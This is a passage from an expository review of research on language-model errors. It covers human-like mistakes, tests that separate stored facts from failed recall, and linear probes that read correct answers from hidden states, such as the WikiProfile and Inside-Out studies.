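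The researchers then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. A transformer moves information between tokens through components called *attention heads*. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali, and others to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the models' answers much less human-like, while switching off the others had less effect than switching off heads at random.

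Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely on pattern matching, in which the whole situation cues a familiar outcome. A model could learn this pattern from text in which stoves heat stews. The error would then be data-inherited even if every sentence in the text were true. But people can learn the same pattern by cooking, so similar errors don't show that the model learned from human mistakes.

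The paper contrasts its account with one in which people reason from a proper model of the world but run short of time, memory or computation. The experiment doesn't settle which account is right, because it never varied how long people or models could think. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their errors were less human-like, which suggests that more capacity or better training can remove many errors. These models differ from the others in both capacity and training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

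The stew result also raises a doubt about the answer key. When over 99% of people choose the "wrong" answer, they may have understood the question differently, perhaps assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. A model that has learned how people use language would answer on the same assumption.

### Choosing the better explanation

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares people and models on *abduction*, which is inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. Each of the 160 problems gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible events in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during the performance.

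Each of the 120 participants answered 40 problems. Arthur gave eight models nearly the same instructions, which asked for a correct answer as quickly as possible. There was no time limit.

People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. The other models showed a similar pattern. Human accuracy was 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% on problems that at least three-quarters got right.

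The comparison for DeepSeek-R1 rests on only 17 errors, because its accuracy was 89.4%. Each problem also had only two options, so everyone who missed it gave the same wrong answer. Agreement on the wrong answer therefore adds no information beyond agreement on which problems are hard.

Human accuracy on these problems was 47.8%, so people were about evenly divided, as they would be if the problems were ambiguous or very difficult. If people shared a false belief about the problems and the model had copied it, human accuracy should be well below 50%. The average could still include a few problems that misled nearly everyone.

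The problems could plausibly be ambiguous because of how they were made. They come from a public dataset in which people wrote the explanations and the BERT model filtered out pairs that were too easy to tell apart. This filtering would tend to keep any problem with a doubtful answer. Arthur argues that the models can't simply have memorised the answers, because they would then have scored close to 100%. This is a reasonable argument against memorised correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the models learned human habits of interpretation.

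Two further results support difficulty as the explanation for the shared errors. The models reasoned for longer on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after Arthur adjusted for text length. On the hardest third of the problems for people, GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.8% at low reasoning effort and 69.2% at high effort. More computation therefore removed some of the errors that the model shared with people, although longer reasoning might also correct inherited errors.

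### What makes a human comparison informative

New questions reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers or a discussion of the usual mistakes. Park and colleagues could check for this exposure because the Korean exam changes every year. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, before the exam that November, yet its accuracy did not drop on the new questions. Writing new questions is easier for puzzles than for popular beliefs, since a misconception has to be old enough for people to have written about it.

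People and models also need to do the same task. The Korean students sat a timed exam and could often choose from several options, whereas the models had to produce their own answers. Studdiford and Lupyan showed people the options only after they had read the problem, but gave the models everything at once. Small differences like these can change which questions are hard. A more useful experiment would give both the same questions and vary how much time people have and how many reasoning tokens models have. If limited computation causes the shared errors, tightening either limit should produce the same wrong answers.

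Agreement between a model and people should be judged against agreement among people, which varies with the difficulty of the images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted photographs by how much the distortion reduced human accuracy. When the distortion was so strong that people were guessing, they agreed much less about which images they could recognise. The ranking of two common network designs by their resemblance to people reversed between mild and strong distortion, which a single average over easy and hard images would have hidden.

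The most direct way to test whether a model copies human errors is to choose errors by how often they appear in writing. People make some mistakes that they rarely write down. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan mention that people often mistake 798 for an odd number, although they know the rule for even numbers. By contrast, the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA* are common on the web. The table shows when each explanation predicts that a model will make the error.

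| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| People often make it | Copying and shared limits | Shared limits only |
| People rarely make it | Copying only | Neither |

An outdated figure that old web pages still repeat might belong in the lower left cell. The upper left cell is the least informative, and most comparisons with people fall there or don't measure how common the error is in text. To fill in the other cells, researchers need a model with public training data, so they can count how often each error occurs in that data. They should also count accurate text that could teach the same pattern, as with stoves and stew.

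Researchers could also run a clean-data control by training a small model only on computer-generated grid puzzles with correct solutions, then collecting its wrong answers to new puzzles. If those answers followed the same wrong rules that people use, the model could not have copied the rules from its training data.

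## Testing by questions whether the right answer is stored

A model that answers a question wrongly may have stored the right answer but failed to produce it. Or it may never have stored the answer, because the training text lacked the fact or the model lacked the capacity to keep it. Comparing the model's errors with human ones doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers can test whether the answer is stored by asking about the same fact in several ways. They don't need access to the model's parameters or training data, so the method works on commercial models.

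A single accuracy score can't show whether a model lacks a fact or stores it but fails to recall it. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that large commercial models wrote about the wrong subject far less often than smaller models did, but had a much smaller advantage on precise details. It attributes the remaining errors to a lack of deeper knowledge, but a failure to recall stored details would produce the same scores.

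### Tests for encoding and knowledge

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives the item that comes first in the source text and asks for the second, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The reverse question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

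Two of the ten questions test *encoding*, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. Both start with the source passage, cut off just before the answer. In one the model finishes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question that replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more test *knowledge* by asking a direct and a reverse question without the passage, each in two wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

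Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out partial answers and refusals. A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage questions. It *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

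Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge with and without thinking, their term for reasoning in writing before answering. They tested encoding only without thinking, to limit the chance that a model would work out a fact it hadn't stored. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both passage questions, and can't answer all four knowledge questions even with thinking |
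| Recall failure | Passes a passage question, but can't answer all four knowledge questions even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Passes a passage question and answers all four knowledge questions without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Passes a passage question, but answers all four knowledge questions only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both passage questions, but answers all four knowledge questions with thinking |

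In the last case, the model might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues collected over 4 million responses from 13 models and used one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade every response. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

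| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. Thinking recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that a model had failed to recall, but less than 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded.

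Larger Gemma 3 models appear to recall a greater share of the facts they store. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the share of encoded facts that a model recalled directly was 6% at 1 billion parameters, 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures did grow as a share of all facts, but mainly because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. Since direct recall improved with size, a recall failure can be a capacity-limited error even though the model had room to store the fact.

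### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was worst for facts from the least-viewed pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed fifth and 84.6% from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 21 points. Thinking narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

Reversing the question also made recall harder. GPT-5 correctly answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. This is a mild form of the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't recall A when given B. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

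In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions and only failed to recall it. The inference is plausible, but a model can reject some options without knowing anything about the subject. For example, one reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. More generally, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, warn that reasonable recognition tests give different results about which facts a model has available.

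The reversal results also make it harder to separate data-inherited errors from capacity-limited ones. The training text was accurate, but it may have stated the fact in only one order. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), models reliably produce a fact only if they saw it in diverse forms during training. More varied text might therefore fix a recall failure without added capacity.

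### Why thinking helps

Saying where Oasis first played requires no chain of reasoning, so it is odd that thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related details, such as the band's early years in Manchester, that help the model retrieve the stored answer.

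With thinking, the models trained to reason were right more consistently, which greater variety in their answers can't explain. The gains were largest on encoded facts, which suggests that thinking helps with retrieval, though a model that has stored one fact about Oasis has probably stored others it could reason from. In three of the Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to reason and were only prompted to, thinking made at least one right answer more likely but consistent success less likely. Greater variety may be the better explanation for those three.

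These gains are compatible with the finding of Zhao, Hooi and Ng that longer reasoning rarely improved factual accuracy. They compared different lengths of reasoning, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared the default amount with none. Most of the benefit may come from the first few recalled details.

Thinking can also introduce mistakes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. Such training may therefore make it possible to recall some of the 11% to 12% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored but couldn't recall even with thinking.

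### How far the definitions create the gap

A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on at least one of two questions, but it must succeed on all four questions to pass the knowledge test. Each rule is reasonable on its own, since reproducing a fact once is evidence that it is stored, and someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded. Together, though, the rules make the encoding test easier to pass than the knowledge test, even when the questions are equally difficult.

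Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and its results on different questions are independent. The test would count 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. This gap looks like a severe recall problem, and the figures are close to GPT-5's actual 95% and 62%. If encoding instead required passing both passage questions and knowledge required passing only one of the four, the same model would score 81% encoded and nearly 100% known.

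The same arithmetic affects the result on rare facts. If the chance of passing each question is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, the gap is 1 percentage point for encoding and 22 for knowledge. This calculation assumes that results are independent, but a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the true distortion must be smaller, though it isn't clear by how much. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on overall success rates, but a model could fail on different facts with each wording and still have the same success rate.

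GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, and failed at least one of the four direct and reverse questions for about 35%. No encoding question asks for the fact in reverse, so part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from testing storage in one direction and recall in both. The improvement from thinking is stronger evidence that recall fails, because the same rule applies to the same facts with and without thinking.

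The source passage may also let a model infer a fact it never stored. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and one that mentions Manchester rules out most of the world's clubs. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess, and encoding in the strongest models stayed nearly complete even when a pass required more than 99% of the graded answers to be correct. This rules out lucky guesses, but a model could still pass by confidently inferring the answer. A useful control would be passages about events after the model's training data ended, where any success would have to come from inference.

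Models are also more likely to store facts from Wikipedia, because other sites copy and repeat them. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure small models too. They caution that their findings may not hold for other text. A score of 95% on these facts is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact that appears once in its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday.

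### Separating ignorance from error

An earlier method varies the prompt but keeps the question the same. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up fewer than 6% of the total.

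They then asked the known questions again with different surrounding text. Llama 3.1 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it named the Arctic fox. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and the text, and erred most often when the prompt included false answers to other questions. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used prompts that resemble ordinary requests, and the models still got 4% to 11% wrong.

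In the 2024 study, adding an instruction to answer factually regardless of problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most about 3% of those on unknown ones. Simhi and colleagues take this as a reason to treat the two kinds of error differently. However, the difference is partly a result of how they selected the questions. They classed questions as known because the model answered them correctly with another prompt, so almost any further change of prompt had a good chance of restoring the right answer.

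The "unknown" label is also less certain than it sounds, because six failures with one wording show that a fact is hard to recall but don't establish whether the model stores it. If a model fails six times to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk, this method labels the fact unknown. If the same model can complete the Wikipedia passage, Calderon and colleagues would call the error a recall failure.

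In *HACK*, any two models went wrong on largely different questions, even among those that both could answer. A falsehood that is common on the web should mislead several models on the same questions, so widespread misconceptions in the training data probably didn't cause most of these errors. This doesn't rule out rarer falsehoods that only one model's training data contained.

### Larger models with the right answer in reach

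Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities can check how close it came to the right answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did this for nine Qwen and Llama assistants with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probability of every token that could begin a correct answer and looked for wrong answers where the total was at least 20%. These made up 16% of the errors in the smallest models, 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model.

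About 80% of these cases are weak evidence that the model had stored the answer, because it generated a correct first token and then continued wrongly. For example, if the answer is Adam Smith and the model generates "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" could come from Levine rather than Smith. The stricter cases, in which the first token fits no correct answer, rose from 2.9% to 6.0% of errors in Qwen and from 3.3% to 10.2% in Llama.

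Some of the stricter cases occur because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. For one question about St Basil's Cathedral, the correct answer had a total probability of 50%, split among "Saint", "St" and another opening. The first token of a wrong answer had 31%, more than any single correct opening, so it was selected.

In larger assistants, the cause was more often a wrong token with a high probability. In the stricter cases, the average probability of the chosen wrong token rose with size from 31% to 57% in the Qwen assistants, but stayed at about 30% in models of the same sizes without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to fine-tuning and not to size alone. Fine-tuning made the models put more probability on one answer, whether or not it was right.

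### Finding the source of the wrong answer

A recall failure rules out missing storage as the cause of an error, but it doesn't show where the wrong answer came from. Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly but, when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, names The Stone Roses. The model may have inherited that false claim from a web page, even though it also learned the correct answer. Or it may have failed to retrieve Oasis and guessed another well-known Manchester band. It may also have taken a shortcut in reasoning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models reach a wrong answer this way even though they can give the relevant facts when asked for them separately.

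The first two explanations can both be true. A false statement in the training data may keep the model from producing the true one, so the same error can be both a recall failure and a data-inherited error. None of the five profiles would reveal this, because they record only whether the model has the right answer, not which wrong answer it gives.

Researchers need to search the training data for the competing falsehood and count how often it appears beside the true statement. Asking the model for its source isn't enough. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* notes that knowledge is no longer attached to its origin once it is in a model's parameters. The search has to cover paraphrases, since Nadkarni and colleagues found that models could still learn facts after keyword searches had removed the obvious passages. If the falsehood is there, retraining without it would show whether it caused the error.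 The error is more likely to be a wrong guess if a thorough search finds nothing.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can use the public web in place of the corpus. They could take a page that repeats the falsehood, cut it off just before the false answer and see whether the model supplies that answer, as in the encoding test. They would also need versions of the page with other false answers, because a model may supply any answer that the preceding text suggests. A model that completes only the version found on the web has probably stored the falsehood, though it may still have given its original wrong answer for another reason.

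## Reading the right answer from internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers with access to the model's internals can record these numbers while it answers a question and look for the right answer in them, even when the model outputs a wrong one. Most commercial models don't allow this access, but where it is available, researchers may find answers this way that no prompt brings out.

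### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Joshi and colleagues used on their arithmetic model. It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that, for example, a statement is true. Researchers record hidden states for examples whose labels they know, then choose w and b to make p high for true statements and low for false ones. The model itself doesn't change.

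Researchers have to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. If each hidden state contains 1,000 numbers, some set of weights will almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers usually report the probe's AUC on new examples. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Some probes look for the right answer itself, and others only predict whether the model's answer is right. The difference matters when the model lacks the fact. A model that was not trained on someone's birthday may still process an unfamiliar name differently, and a probe could use that difference to predict that the model's answer is wrong, even though the true date is nowhere in the model.

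If a probe finds the right answer, the model probably stored it or worked it out, so the error is less likely to come from a lack of storage or computation.

### Right answers that models never generate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For one question, they calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

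The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to mark them, and added the true answer if it was not among them. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer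 with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. They compared each of two correct answers from the model with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs.

| Score | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
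| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and no answer reached 0.5. These low values don't affect K, which measures only the order of the answers.

On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score (as 0.7 is to 0.5, for example). The relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 samples. Accuracy was 21.2% with greedy decoding and 23.7% when the probe picked from the samples. It would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

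This is good evidence of recall failure. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the external scores involved no such training. The probe could have learned, for example, that "BMW engines" is an unlikely name for a company. Training a classifier on the same labels, but giving it only the text, would show how much of the gap comes from such clues.

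### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for the point at which a model loses a right answer. They gave the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 trials used 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names.

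The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90%. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

Most of this information was also in the model's output scores. The *answer margin* is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES if the margin is above zero. The margins were above zero on every trial but tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the trials by margin, without a probe or any training, gave an AUC of 0.89.

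Suppose the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero, but a threshold of 2.93 would make both answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold to 29 structures at a time and got 2.93 on average. On the structures left out, the fitted thresholds raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, cutting errors from 600 to about 228. Using the median margin as the threshold needed no labels and worked equally well, but only because half of the conclusions were valid.

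Putting four solved examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, for much the same reason. The average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, while the ranking of the trials stayed broadly similar. The solved examples that changed the scaling curves of Wei and colleagues may have worked partly in this way. If so, some of the errors those examples removed came from a badly placed threshold and are weak evidence of what the models could work out.

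Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90%. Since no single threshold on the original margins matched that accuracy, the reasoning probably added useful computation. Some of the errors that remained after moving the threshold therefore look capacity-limited.

#### Where the habit of saying YES came from

The bias towards YES looks more like a weakness of small models than a habit inherited from the training text, even though changing one number largely corrects it. When Villuri and colleagues tested the models before instruction tuning, the 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time, whereas the 4B model's margins were centred close to zero. Text in which people agree more often than they disagree could teach a model to agree, but if the two models were trained on similar text, the larger one should have learned the habit at least as well.

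The right threshold also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording was only 63% to 75% accurate on another wording whose margins were centred on a different value.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Their measure, K, depends only on how the scores rank answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

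### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance.

| Case | Answer margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks trials well | Ranks trials well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks trials well | Reading the hidden states |
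| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

In practice the cases overlap. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe scored 0.08 higher than the margin, which suggests that a little of the information was concealed.

Checking the "absent" case requires a task that the model can't do and that gives a probe nothing else to learn from. Villuri and colleagues wrote a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The task is to determine whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position is the true end of another path with the same number of steps, so true and false positions look alike as groups. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.50.

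| Model and task | Model's own answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, logic | All YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| 0.6B, maze with 2–3 steps | All YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 0.6B, maze with 4–6 steps | All YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The 0.6B model gave the same answers on all three tasks, but for different reasons. On long paths, the right answer was almost undetectable, which suggests that the model couldn't keep track of the ant without writing out its steps. On short paths, the model seems to have partly worked out the answer, and more of that was hidden than on the logic task. A 1.7B model's margins reached an AUC of 0.80 on the maze task, which supports the view that capacity limited the smaller model.

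The 8B model had lower accuracy on the logic task because its replies in 113 trials contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing its answers from the margin instead, with a fitted threshold, gave 94.2% accuracy.

One result fits none of the three cases. When the labels were the letters A and B instead of words with a relevant meaning, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters. Reversing the labels would correct this, but moving the threshold would not.

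### Controls for a successful probe

A probe can score well without detecting anything the model has learned about the answer. Good experiments therefore compare the probe's predictions with predictions made from simpler sources of the same information.

#### The visible text

Some false conclusions look false even without their premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, making the logic impossible to check, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises. For conclusions made false by negation, its AUC without the premises was 0.93. The best evidence that the probe's performance depends on the premises comes from conclusions in which two participants had swapped roles, which changed the order of the words but not the words themselves. For these, its AUC was 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

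The problem is worse when models write their own answers. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and then tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and format, gave an AUC of at least 0.95, while probes on hidden states reached about 0.83. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone.

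Another check uses questions with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires, such as outside information. One of their test questions states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, then immediately asks for that number. The title suggests a need for live data, but the question already contains the answer. On questions like this, probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points.

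#### The model's output scores

A probe shows that a network holds information its output doesn't reveal only if it outperforms the answer margin or a similar measure of confidence. Often the improvement is small. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe's signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output information raised AUC by 0.002 to 0.060. The smallest gains came on a task where the output information was already nearly perfect, so they don't show that the hidden states were uninformative.

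Hidden states can predict correctness only slightly better than features of the question, such as its category. In the small models studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the improvement was about 3 percentage points or less.

#### Unseen problems and unseen facts

A probe trained and tested on the same kinds of problem can learn their peculiarities, so Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures instead of random trials. The probe's AUC was at least 0.90 on all 30 structures, although they all came from the same kind of logic task.

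For factual questions, it is useful to compare probe scores on facts from the training data with scores on facts that can't have been in it. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LUMOS* using OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. Their linear probes scored between 71% and 83% on material from the training text, and between 51% and 64% on events after the models' release. We would expect such a gap if probes read stored facts. However, this gap probably overstates the difference, because Ye and colleagues kept only the later questions that every model consistently got wrong.

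They also report that probes scored 84% on rare facts from the training text, while the models' multiple-choice answers were right only 54% of the time. The two measures have different chance levels, so the 30-point gap overstates or understates the recall problem by an unknown amount.

#### Another model's activity

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own mistakes that another model's hidden states don't. They trained two probes to predict which questions Llama would get right, one using Llama's hidden states and the other using Gemma's. They did this for each pairing of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

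On the full question sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its mistakes little or no better than another model's hidden states did. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's mistakes quite well just by detecting which questions were hard for Gemma.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states now gave better predictions. They measure the advantage as

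share of gap closed = (AUC_own − AUC_other) / (1 − AUC_other),

which was about 5%. In mathematics there was no advantage, and on one of the two problem sets the other model's hidden states usually gave better predictions.

The factual advantage is small in absolute terms. In one comparison, for Gemma on trivia questions, it was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap, which implies AUCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, both close to guessing. Part of the difference may also come from the other model's probe doing worse than it should. That probe learned to use signs of the other model's success, and on these questions the other model succeeds exactly when the first model fails.

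Still, the contrast between the subjects makes sense, because the facts a model recalls depend on its particular training and memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. If different models struggle with the same problems, that is consistent with a capacity limit, but models trained on similar text could also share inherited errors.

### What a truth signal tracks

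Many researchers have found that a single linear probe can separate true statements from false ones across a range of subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small transformer to find out how the signal these probes detect could form.

Each of their synthetic training examples has four parts: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In natural language, an example might pair France's capital with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. In 99% of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it notices whether the first one was correct. When there are many possible attributes, noticing this lowers its average penalty on the second attribute by

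−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of true examples. The saving is 0.69 when half the examples are true but only 0.06 when 99% are.

The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability when the first statement was false. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same sequence in small transformers trained on simple English sentences.

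They also looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence because the label marks events that the article says did not happen, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

#### Models trained on falsehoods

In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If that attribute were false in the real world, the same process should still mark it as true. A truth probe might then confirm an inherited error instead of exposing it.

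The false attributes were also random, like the errors Krestnikov planted, so the model had no false rule to memorise. With coherent errors, it could learn both the true rule and the false one. It might still form a signal that separates the two kinds of text, but the experimenter's labels would be needed to identify which kind was true. In a small example, Joshi and colleagues' probes could recover both the true answer and the false one from an arithmetic model.

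Slocum and colleagues compared how Llama 3.3 represents planted and genuine facts. After training on synthetic documents, the model often represented plausible falsehoods much like facts it had learned in pretraining, so linear probes had trouble distinguishing them. The probes could still distinguish falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, and falsehoods that appeared only in the prompt, even when the model repeated them. A probe may therefore miss an error that the model has thoroughly learned, even if it can detect one that the model is only repeating from its prompt.

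Errors that nobody planted show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, so the model could inherit this error from sentences that are all true.

Cheang and colleagues asked two models for 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. Probes on its hidden states separated the other errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUCs for associated errors were only 0.58 to 0.69.

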